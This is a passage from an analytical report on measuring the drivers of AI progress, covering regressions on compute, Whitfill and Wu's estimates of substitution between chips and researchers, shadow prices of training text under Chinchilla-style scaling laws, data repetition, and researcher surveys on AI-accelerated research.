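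The compute coefficient of 0.0608 has a standard error of 0.0593, so a 95 percent interval for compute's contribution runs from about −0.04 to 0.14 a year. Even if the total of 0.083 were exact, the interval for the residual would run from −0.06 to 0.13. Merali notes that the compute estimate is imprecise, but the paper's abstract gives the 56 and 44 percent figures without that caveat. Without the controls for profession and task, the coefficient falls to 0.046 and compute's contribution to 0.036, which is less than half the total.

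The standard errors may also be too small. The compute regression has 316 observations, but they come from at most 13 models. If one model were unusually pleasant to work with, everyone who used it would be faster, but the calculation treats those people as independent evidence about compute.

The release-date regression also includes workers who had no AI, assigning them a date of month zero, while the compute regression leaves them out. Suppose every model came out in month 24 and saved workers the same 10 percent of their time. The release-date regression would still show progress of about 5 percent a year, because it would spread the benefit of having any AI over two years. The compute regression would show no gain from more compute, so the whole 5 percent would go into the residual.

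A regression on compute alone also errs in the other direction. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it attributes some of the algorithmic progress to compute. Merali mentions putting both variables into one regression, but his tables do not include that regression. Thirteen models would probably be too few to separate the two effects anyway.

The weight on compute also depends on who produces the output. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, ten times as much compute raised their grades by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. Grades did not rise with compute when people did the same tasks with the models' help, because people often made the best models' answers worse.

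### What labs bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from purchases. Let experimental compute E cost r per unit and research labor L cost w. With a CES function, research effort is

R = [a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As in the budget method, each price equals μ times the input's marginal product:

r = μ·a·E^(ρ−1)·R^(1−ρ)

w = μ·(1 − a)·L^(ρ−1)·R^(1−ρ)

Dividing the wage equation by the compute equation removes both μ and R:

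w/r = [(1 − a)/a]·(E/L)^(1−ρ)

Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(E/L) = σ·ln[a/(1 − a)] + σ·ln(w/r)

An analyst can therefore plot compute per researcher against the wage relative to the price of compute, both in logarithms, and estimate σ from the slope. Research productivity cancels out of this relationship if it multiplies the whole production function.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024. Eleven were from DeepMind and the rest from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Headcounts included all staff. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each lab probably used, divided by the chips' speed. With a separate constant for each lab, the slope was 2.58, with a standard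 error of 0.34. The standard error rose to 0.68 when Whitfill and Wu allowed for uncertainty in the figures they had estimated.

A σ of 2.58 would mean that compute's weight has risen a lot. The ratio of compute's weight to labor's is proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1), where w/r is the wage divided by the price of compute. If compute's weight is 0.75 now, it would have been 0.07 when chips cost ten times as much relative to wages.

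Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of chips. A lab can run N = b·E/T of them, where T is training compute and b is larger if smaller experiments are informative. One experiment costs r·T/b. Putting N in place of E, and this cost in place of r, gives

ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T

Adding just one variable, ln T, to the regression lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.30 allowing for guesswork. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but zero is well within the error. If σ were zero, researchers and experiments would be useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

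In an online discussion of the results, a commenter pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency is A, a unit of effective compute costs r/A. Whitfill and Wu assumed that A doubled every eight months, re-estimated the raw-compute version with the lower price, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The estimate from the version with frontier experiments did not change, because better algorithms make the experiment and the large training run cheaper by the same factor.

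The same purchases can produce all these answers. Suppose, for example, that chips halve in price relative to wages, compute per researcher rises sixfold, training runs grow tenfold and algorithmic efficiency triples.

| What the lab is buying | Price relative to wages | Quantity per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Falls 2-fold | Rises 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Frontier-scale experiments | Rises 5-fold | Falls 40 percent | 0.3 |
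| Compute, with algorithmic progress in the price only | Falls 6-fold | Rises 6-fold | 1.0 |
| Compute, with algorithmic progress in price and quantity | Falls 6-fold | Rises 18-fold | 1.6 |

A modest fall in the price of raw compute seems to have caused a sixfold increase in purchases, so chips look like good substitutes for people. Including algorithmic progress makes the fall in price larger, so the same increase looks like a weaker response. Frontier-scale experiments, however, became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. The lab hardly cut its experiments per researcher in response, which suggests that people can't replace experiments.

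The last row of the table shows a problem with the 0.89. If algorithmic progress triples the effective compute a lab gets from each chip, it changes the quantity of effective compute as well as its price, so the left side of the equation should be ln(A·E/L). Whitfill and Wu adjusted only the price. Their corrected equation can't be right when σ is one, because a lab's spending shares are then constant and A should have no effect on how many chips it buys per researcher.

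If all the series grew steadily, adjusting both price and quantity would give a slope that is a weighted average of 2.58 and 1, which cannot be below 1. We can estimate this slope from the published figures. An A that doubles every eight months grows by 1.04 log points a year. For the slope to fall from 2.58 to 0.89, wages must have risen by about 0.55 log points a year relative to chip prices, and compute per employee by about 1.41. Adding 1.04 to both gives 2.45/1.59, or roughly 1.5. On this rough calculation, the correction does not turn chips and researchers into complements.

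Whitfill and Wu prefer the version with frontier experiments. They argue that if the version with raw compute were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer. They call this argument far from conclusive, since both versions could be wrong. When the data are limited to observations from 2020 onward, the raw-compute estimate is 1.49 (standard error 0.67), which is compatible with complements, substitutes or Cobb-Douglas.

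### The fixed one-third ratio

Labs do not publish how much compute they use for research each year. Whitfill and Wu estimated each lab's training compute from its known models and assumed that research compute was always one-third of it. The ratio comes from OpenAI's reported 2024 spending on research and training compute.

This assumption is most damaging in the version with frontier experiments. If E is always T/3, then N is always b/3, so every lab ran the same number of frontier experiments in every year. The left side of the regression is ln T − ln L − ln 3, and the right side already contains ln T, so only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, labs had 0.10 percent more staff when relative wages were one percent higher. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of E to T has changed,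 since they are in effect assuming a constant number of experiments.

The one-third figure is probably far too low. Denain and Wu's ratios imply that R&D compute outside the final runs was 3.4 to about 9 times as large as the compute for the final runs. Another commenter calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method gives an estimate of about $30 million for OpenAI's research compute, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024.

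Whitfill and Wu replied that an error by a constant factor does not matter, because it changes only the constant term. That is correct only if the factor does not move with relative prices. If the true ratio of research to training compute rose tenfold while wages rose tenfold relative to chip prices, the estimate for raw compute would be too low by one. It would be too high by one if the ratio fell tenfold instead. The ratio differs almost threefold among the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, so I see little reason to think it stayed constant for a decade.

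### Inputs that rise together and labs that expect progress

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for estimating how research inputs turn into ideas, lists scarce data and strongly correlated measures among the main obstacles. Correlated inputs make estimates very sensitive to small errors, as in the Soviet data. Suppose the true weights on compute and staff are both 0.5, and the logarithms of a lab's inputs and output, relative to a starting year, are as follows.

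| Year | Compute | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.05 |

The first two years show only that the weights sum to one. The split between compute and staff can be estimated only from the extra 0.1 in staff in the third year. Measuring that year's output as 3.10, an error of about 5 percent, would make the fitted weights zero on compute and one on staff, while measuring it as 3.00 would reverse them.

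A regression can also go wrong because labs choose their inputs. Economists call this endogeneity, and *Production Function Estimation* notes that they have discussed it since the 1940s. For example, suppose a lab's true output elasticity of compute is 0.30. Its researchers find an idea that would speed up progress by 20 percent without more compute, and its managers respond by doubling compute. Progress rises by 0.21 log points because of the added compute and 0.18 because of the idea. An analyst who sees only that compute doubled and progress rose by 0.39 log points calculates an elasticity of 0.56.

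All the performance regressions tend to overstate the productivity of compute, because better ideas and more compute often go together. The computer vision teams with the most promising ideas may also have persuaded someone to give them more chips. Developers of language models usually test a method at small scale before they pay for a large run, so the largest models use methods that had already worked. Including a constant for each developer removes only advantages that last for the whole period.

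Whitfill and Wu's regression does not include output, but its estimate of σ can still be biased when something raises both wages and chip purchases. For example, if researchers learn to make better use of chips, labs will pay them more and also buy more chips for each of them. The regression would attribute the extra chips to the higher wages, making the estimate of σ too high.

### Substitution and biased progress

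Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that, even with perfect data on prices, inputs and output for a single economy, an analyst cannot recover both the elasticity of substitution σ and the bias of technical change without further assumptions. Technical change is biased if it raises the usefulness of one input relative to another. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, quote them as saying that the same data could have come from a production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points".

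The purchasing equation shows why. With a bias term B that can change over time, it becomes

ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + B(t)

In the earlier example, chips halve in price relative to wages and compute per researcher rises sixfold. If σ is 2.58, the price change explains the whole rise. If σ is 1, the price change explains a factor of 2, and technical change that favored compute explains the remaining factor of 3. If σ is 0.5, the price change explains a factor of 1.4 and technical change a factor of 4.2. For any σ, an analyst can choose B(t) in each year so that the equation fits exactly.

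Whitfill and Wu make a different assumption about B in each version. With raw compute, they assume B is constant. With frontier experiments, they assume the need for compute grows in step with training runs. They can't determine from their data which assumption is true, so it is not surprising that σ moved from one extreme to the other.

Progress in AI is very likely to be biased toward particular inputs, because methods that work well at scale make chips more useful and coding assistants make researchers more productive. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology raises the AI research input from each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

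An analyst can get around the theorem by restricting how the bias may change, for example by assuming it grows at a steady rate. McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma, in *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, tested this approach on simulated data. They found conditions under which estimating the production function together with the equations for input demand recovers both σ and the bias.

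The method has worked less well on real data. Stewart and Li applied a similar one to official Canadian accounts for 1961–2012, which measured output, capital and labor consistently throughout. Several quite different sets of parameters fit well, and neither the elasticity of substitution (σ) nor the biases of technical change were well determined. AI analysts have much shorter records, and many of their numbers are guesses.

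### Remedies that need unpublished data

One remedy for endogeneity is an instrument, a variable that changes an input for reasons unrelated to expected progress. Whitfill and Wu used the local wages of skilled workers, which affect what a lab pays but should not directly affect how it does research. With this instrument, their estimates became 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments. But local wages tend to rise over time, as do labs' compute and staff, so the instrument may reflect that shared trend. Local wages also become a fairly weak predictor of the relative price once the regression includes training compute.

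A delay in connecting one data center to the power grid would be a better instrument, since it would reduce one lab's compute for reasons unrelated to its research. To use it, an analyst would need to know how much experimental compute the lab lost each month, and labs do not publish this.

Proxy-variable methods try to infer how productive managers expected their firm to be from how much of another input they bought. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which sets out a plan for studying firms that use AI, describes a standard version in two steps. First, the analyst regresses output on a flexible function of labor, capital and materials to remove measurement error. Materials serve as the proxy because a firm that expects a productive year orders more of them. Second, the analyst assumes that productivity depends on last year's productivity plus a surprise, and looks for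 the elasticities that make the surprise unrelated to this year's capital and last year's labor. The firm chose both before the surprise, so neither should be correlated with it.

For an AI lab, compute rented at short notice might take the place of materials. An analyst would still need separate data series for short-term compute, long-term compute, researchers and research output, covering many labs over several years. No lab publishes all of these. The assumption about timing is also doubtful if a lab can move chips from serving customers to research within days.

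Panel methods follow many firms over time and compare each firm with itself. Whitfill and Wu did this by including a constant for each lab, but four labs provide very little variation. All four face nearly the same chip prices in any year, so most of the change in relative prices is again a shared trend. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) extends these methods to let technical change favor one input, as the 1978 theorem requires, but it also relies on data from individual firms.

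Money is a poor measure of output for any of these methods. *Production Function Estimation* revisits an argument from the 1950s that the value of output equals payments to labor plus payments to capital by definition. If revenue is w·L + r·K, then its growth is

g(V) = s(L)·[g(w) + g(L)] + s(K)·[g(r) + g(K)]

where s(L) and s(K) are the shares of revenue that go to labor and capital. This looks like a production function, and a regression of revenue on staff and chips can fit it very well while only recovering the revenue shares. Test accuracy and algorithmic efficiency avoid this problem because they are not sums of payments.

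Labs could supply some of the missing numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report the share of their AI research spending that goes to compute, and considers this highly feasible because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. These reports would help measure cost shares, but estimating σ or the output elasticities would also require quantities, prices and a measure of results.

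## Weights for data that was never bought

Labs collected most of their training text from the public web for almost nothing, so its weight is near zero when weights are based on spending. That weight could still be right even though training fails without text, because a lab can depend completely on an input and gain nothing from one percent more of it.

The weight for data is its shadow price, which is what one more unit would add to the model. This is easy to confuse with what a lab paid for the data or what it would cost to produce the data again. The price paid is a good substitute if the lab could have had as much more as it wanted at that price, which was roughly true of web text when models were small. It stops being a good substitute once the lab has used all the good text it can find, because the lab can't get more at that price.

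### What one more token adds

Researchers can calculate a shadow price for text by doing something no economist can do with a national economy, which is to run production again with less of one input. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, usually called the Chinchilla formula after the model they built with it:

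L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little text.

The published values of the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published fit worse. The original constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones give about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants are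 E = 1.8172, P = 482.01, α = 0.3478, Q = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, with a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports Chinchilla's guidance on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

Training compute, T, is again about 6·N·D operations. With T fixed, a lab can train on more tokens only by making the model smaller. The gains from each, per log point, are

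V(N) = αP/N^α and V(D) = βQ/D^β

so one percent more tokens, with N unchanged, lowers the loss by about 0.01·V(D).

If text is free and unlimited, the lab adds tokens and shrinks the model until V(D) falls to V(N). When T is 6 × 10^23 operations, this happens at 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens, where both gains are 0.0278. One more token would still lower the loss, but the compute needed to process it could lower the loss just as much in a larger model. The lab would therefore pay nothing for the token, so text has a scarcity price of zero.

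The correct weight on text is then also zero. Datasets still grow from year to year, but the weight on compute already accounts for that growth, because a lab with four times the compute roughly doubles both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Adding a separate term for tokens would count their growth twice.

Now suppose that only 500 billion tokens exist and the lab uses each of them once. The rest of its compute goes into a larger model, with 200 billion parameters. Writing U for the number of unique tokens and replacing N with T/(6U) gives

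L = E + P·(6U/T)^α + Q/U^β

Differentiating with respect to the logarithms of T and U gives a weight of V(N) for compute and V(U) − V(N) for text. V(N) is subtracted because processing more text with fixed compute requires a smaller model. In this example, V(N) is 0.0197 and V(U) is 0.0401, so text has a weight of 0.0204, about 1.04 times the weight for compute.

The shadow price follows from the two weights. One more token lowers the loss by 0.0204/U, or 4.1 × 10^−14, net of the compute needed to process it. One more operation lowers it by 0.0197/T, or 3.3 × 10^−26. The lab would give up about 1.2 trillion operations to get one more token, in addition to the 1.2 trillion needed to train on it. If the whole run cost $1 million, the text would be worth $1.04 million at this price, or about $2 per million tokens.

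If compute rises tenfold while text stays at 500 billion tokens, the weight on text rises from 1.04 to 3.5 times the weight on compute. The uncorrected constants would give 1.7 instead of 1.04 in the original example. These ratios don't depend on the scale used for capability, as long as capability depends only on the loss.

### Training on the same text again

Labs can also train on the same text several times, which makes a shortage much less costly. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes their results: up to about four passes over the data did almost no harm compared with fresh text, useful gains continued until about 16, and they ended at 40. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

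D_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Here r is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* controls how fast repeated text loses value. The first repeat counts almost as much as fresh text, and D_eff cannot exceed U·(1 + R*).

Let v be the average value of all the tokens the lab processes and m the value of the last repeated token, both as fractions of a fresh token's value. Extra compute lets the lab process more repeated tokens, each worth m, while extra unique text lets it replace repeats with more valuable fresh tokens. The derivation from the previous example then gives text a weight of (v/m − 1) times the weight on compute. On the first pass, v and m both equal 1, so text gets no weight.

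If R* is 15, the lab with 500 billion tokens should make about 2.5 passes over them, where v is 0.97 and m is 0.905. Text's weight then falls from 1.04 to 0.07 times compute's weight, so text is hardly scarce by this formula.

Later experiments suggest that the formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition. It assumes that extra passes over the data can stop helping but never make the model worse. Real models eventually overfit, memorizing details of the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

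Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows with the number of extra passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. They then trained the models that each formula gave as optimal. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the effective-data formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. So a lab with plenty of compute may do better to enlarge the model than to keep repeating text.

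Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly by comparing each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model on different amounts of fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 passes, which is between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which the 2023 formula rules out.

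In their fitted model, a lab with 500 million unique tokens reaches its lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss, however the lab divides it between parameters and passes. Compute therefore has zero weight at that point, and text has all the weight. At the same 5.3 passes, the 2023 formula with R* at 15 would give text only about a fifth of compute's weight.

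Chai and Xiong used small models, with at most 361 million parameters in the main experiment, and one training recipe throughout. The recipe matters a lot because strong weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training, cut the overfitting penalty in Lovelace and colleagues' formula by about 70 percent. The point where compute stops helping therefore depends on current methods as well as the amount of text.

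Kim and colleagues studied a more extreme data shortage, with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength, larger models kept improving, and the loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss only about 0.035 lower than the model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their fitted curves for different amounts of text imply that one percent more text would lower the loss about ten times as much as one percent more parameters.

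They went further by averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. The estimated best loss fell from 3.75 under the standard recipe to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This is algorithmic progress, but it has no finite value in units of compute, because no amount of compute would get the standard recipe to 3.17 on the same 200 million tokens. An analyst who assumes that better algorithms only multiply compute cannot account for it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also defines its target as the best loss attainable on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute, so compute has no weight in that setting by construction.

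Outsiders can't easily tell how scarce text is at the leading labs. Kim and colleagues cite growth of about 3 percent a year for web text and fourfold a year for training compute, so the shortage should get worse. Its severity depends heavily on what text a lab is willing to use. Code, mathematics and less common languages run short long before ordinary web pages. The way a lab repeats its text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that with the same numbers of parameters, unique tokens and passes, repeating the data one chunk at a time raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

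### What it would cost to write the text

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves almost no time to think. They set pay at $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At these rates, a novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560. The encyclopedia's fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

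Even so, the text would have cost more than the training for every model they studied. They summarize the ratio of text cost to training cost as 10 to 1,000, although they also give a ratio of 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. A high ratio can reflect cheap training as well as a large dataset. One dataset would have cost eight of ten large developers more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of them more than all of it.

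If these were real expenses, text would have a cost share of between 0.91 and 0.999 in a budget of text and training. But Kandpal and Raffel wanted to know what developers owe to writers, and replacement cost is a reasonable starting point for that question but a poor guide to what another token would add. At three-quarters of a word per token, their rates come to about $1,600 per million tokens. In the earlier example, a lab that could not repeat its text would have paid about $2 for the same amount. No lab would commission text at 800 times its value, so the replacement cost shows only that paying people to write ordinary text would be a bad way to relieve the shortage.

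The shadow price rises with the compute budget, so a lab with far more compute might pay far more than $2. It might also pay well for text from which a model can learn something it can't learn from the web. But people wrote most web text for reasons other than training models, so the cost of writing it need not be related to its value to a model.

### What labs do pay for

Labs do buy some data by licensing text and images from publishers and platforms. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements with The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley, Vox Media, Reddit and Shutterstock. A license fee is an imperfect measure of marginal product, because the lab may also be paying for protection from a lawsuit and might pay even for text it already has.

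Labs also pay experts to write and grade answers, and they buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks that models practice on. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of this spending and suggest building partial ones from the revenue of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. It also puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, including spending on environments, in the billions.

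The cost-share theorem applies better to these purchases than to web text, since a lab can usually order more at about the same price. Data's weight depends on which compute spending the analyst counts. Suppose Anthropic spent $1 billion on data in the first half of 2026. If the analyst counts the full $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure bill that EconoTimes reports, data would be 10 percent of the total. If the analyst counts only final training runs, and these took 10 to 20 percent of $6 billion in R&D compute, data's share would be between 45 and 63 percent.

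That range probably overstates the weight on data, because a lab can use the same environment to train several models and to run experiments. An analyst should spread its cost over all those uses, as with any other capital good. Synthetic data, which AI models write, makes the weight on data look too low. Its cost is part of the compute bill, so a lab that makes its own training data may appear to spend little on data.

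### How each price changes the residual

In the earlier example, where training compute rose fourfold in a year, ignoring data left a training-stage residual of 0.92 log points. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate that training datasets double every eight months, which is growth of 1.04 log points a year. Including data lowers the residual by 1.04 log points times the ratio of data's weight to compute's weight.

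| Price used for text | Text's weight divided by compute's | Residual, log points |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for web text | 0 | 0.92 |
| Shadow price, about 2.5 passes | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Shadow price, no repetition | 1.04 | −0.16 |
| Replacement cost, low end | 10 | −9.5 |

The last row would mean that algorithms became more than 10,000 times less efficient in a year, which is absurd, and the third row is also suspect. The compute weight behind these figures comes from a regression on historical models whose datasets usually grew with their compute, so it already includes part of the effect of data. Subtracting data growth separately removes that part twice.

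Ignoring a real shortage causes the opposite error. Suppose a lab with 500 billion tokens quadruples its compute in a year, while its text grows by 3 percent and it uses each token once. The Chinchilla formula predicts that loss will fall by 0.022, compared with 0.034 if text were unlimited. If the loss fell by 0.034, an analyst who assumed unlimited text would report no algorithmic progress. But without better algorithms, the lab would have needed another 3.2-fold increase in compute to get that result from its limited text, so the correct residual is 1.16 log points. Repeating the text would make this error smaller.

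### Better data counted as better algorithms

So far, this report has measured data by the number of tokens and treated all tokens as equally good. But labs have learned to select better text, and most estimates of algorithmic progress include the gains from doing so. Ho and colleagues, for example, estimate each model's algorithmic quality from its capability and training compute, with no term for data. If two labs use the same algorithm, the one with the cleaner dataset therefore appears to have the better algorithm.

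Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has had a far larger effect than most recent changes to algorithms. Epoch AI finds this plausible, partly because model designs have changed so little. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the differences in design hardly seem large enough to explain that. Epoch AI offers a second explanation, that some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale, but doubts that either accounts for the whole increase.

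*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports the most direct test. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

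When the researchers compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with those of 2025, efficiency had improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is well below the 44-fold product of the separate gains. The experiment therefore doesn't determine a single share for data, because the share depends on which gain is counted first. Data accounts for 52 percent of the joint gain in log points if the recipes are first credited with their full 3.7-fold gain, and 92 percent if data is first credited with its full 12-fold gain. Data contributes more than the recipes in either case.

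It may not describe large models well either. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they probably benefit more from filtering. Many recipe changes also matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. The choice of benchmarks affected the results too. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, did worse than an older set of web pages, perhaps because the benchmarks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English.

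It is sometimes right to count better data as algorithmic progress. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages. Working out which pages to keep is research, and can involve training a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. A better filter therefore belongs in the residual of the training stage, just as a better optimizer does. But when a lab buys text from experts, it is paying for more of an input, and leaving that text out of the inputs makes the residual too large.

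Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also inflates the residual. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If the analyst counts only the small model's compute, this looks like a roughly 30-fold gain in efficiency. Some of the teacher's compute should also count as an input, since it produced the training data.

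The distinction also affects forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering existing text is probably a one-time gain, while labs may be able to keep expanding the data supply for later stages of training, perhaps with AI systems building the environments. A residual that is mostly filtering could therefore shrink even if research effort keeps growing.

An analyst should count better data only once, however it is classified. Suppose an analyst starts with a common estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year (1.10 log points), and adds the experiment's rate of 1.51-fold a year (0.41 log points) for better datasets. If the first estimate had no data term, it already included the improvement in datasets, so the analyst has counted up to 0.41 log points twice, more than a third of the original estimate.

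## Weights from researchers' judgement and direct trials

People who run AI experiments for a living have opinions about how much faster they would progress with more colleagues or more chips, and an analyst can turn such an opinion into a weight. Suppose a research manager says that doubling the staff, with the same chips, would multiply the pace of progress by m. Doubling adds ln 2 to the logarithm of the input and ln m to the logarithm of the output, so the output elasticity is

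ε = ln m / ln 2

If m is 1.25, the elasticity is 0.32.

In the research stage, the pace of progress is P·R^λ, where R is research effort. Asking researchers how much a change in labor would affect that pace therefore estimates λ times labor's weight in R. A low answer could reflect a low weight, meaning that researchers matter little compared with chips, or a low λ, meaning that any extra input mostly duplicates existing work, and one question can't separate the two.

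### Three questions for managers

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They suggest this as an easy way to learn whether researchers and compute can replace each other, but report no answers yet.

Suppose a manager answers 1.25 for researchers and 1.35 for compute, which gives elasticities of 0.32 and 0.43. If the manager answers 1.69 for both together, which is the product of the first two answers, the inputs combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function. Then λ is about 0.75, and dividing each elasticity by λ gives weights of 0.43 on researchers and 0.57 on compute.

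If the inputs are complements, doubling both brings more than the product, because each relieves a shortage of the other. With a CES function, we can calculate σ from the size of the difference. Measure both inputs relative to today, and let a be compute's current weight. Doubling compute alone makes R^ρ equal to a·2^ρ + (1 − a), and doubling researchers alone makes it a + (1 − a)·2^ρ. These add up to 1 + 2^ρ, whatever a is. Since the pace is proportional to R^λ, the answers must satisfy

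1.25^(ρ/λ) + 1.35^(ρ/λ) = 1 + 2^ρ

The third answer gives λ, and the nonzero solution for ρ gives σ. In the table, the first two answers are fixed and the third varies.

| Pace with both doubled | λ | σ | Compute's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 0.65 | Infinite | 0.59 |
| 1.62 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 1.69 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1.76 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

Compute's weight hardly depends on the third answer, so the first two are enough to estimate it. But σ is extremely sensitive to the third. An answer of "about 1.7" is consistent with chips and researchers being either substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates from prices disagreed on the same question. Asking many managers would average out their random errors but not a mistake they all share.

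The wording of the question has to make clear that "twice the compute" means experimental compute, or managers will include the benefit of larger training runs. They also need to know how long the lab has had to adjust, because new researchers may slow a team down in their first month.

### What researchers have said so far

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a much larger change than a doubling, in which each employee would have 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while the compute for experiments and training kept growing as before. They then asked how long it would take to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. The last column below divides the logarithm of the speed-up by the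 logarithm of 900, the factor by which labor rises.

| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 | 2–2.5 | 0.10–0.13 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 | 2.5–3.3 | 0.13–0.18 |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 | 5–10 | 0.24–0.34 |

These are averages over a 900-fold increase in labor, so they are weak evidence of the effect of one percent more staff today. If labor's weight is now 0.5 and λ is one, 900 times as much labor speeds up research 30-fold under Cobb-Douglas, about 10-fold with a σ of 0.83, and 4.5-fold with a σ of 0.7. With a σ of 0.7, the calculation in the table would give an elasticity of 0.22, less than half the current weight.

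The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' progress to come only about three times faster. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow, from threefold over the first three years' progress to between five- and tenfold over ten years' progress. Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. All five came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress.

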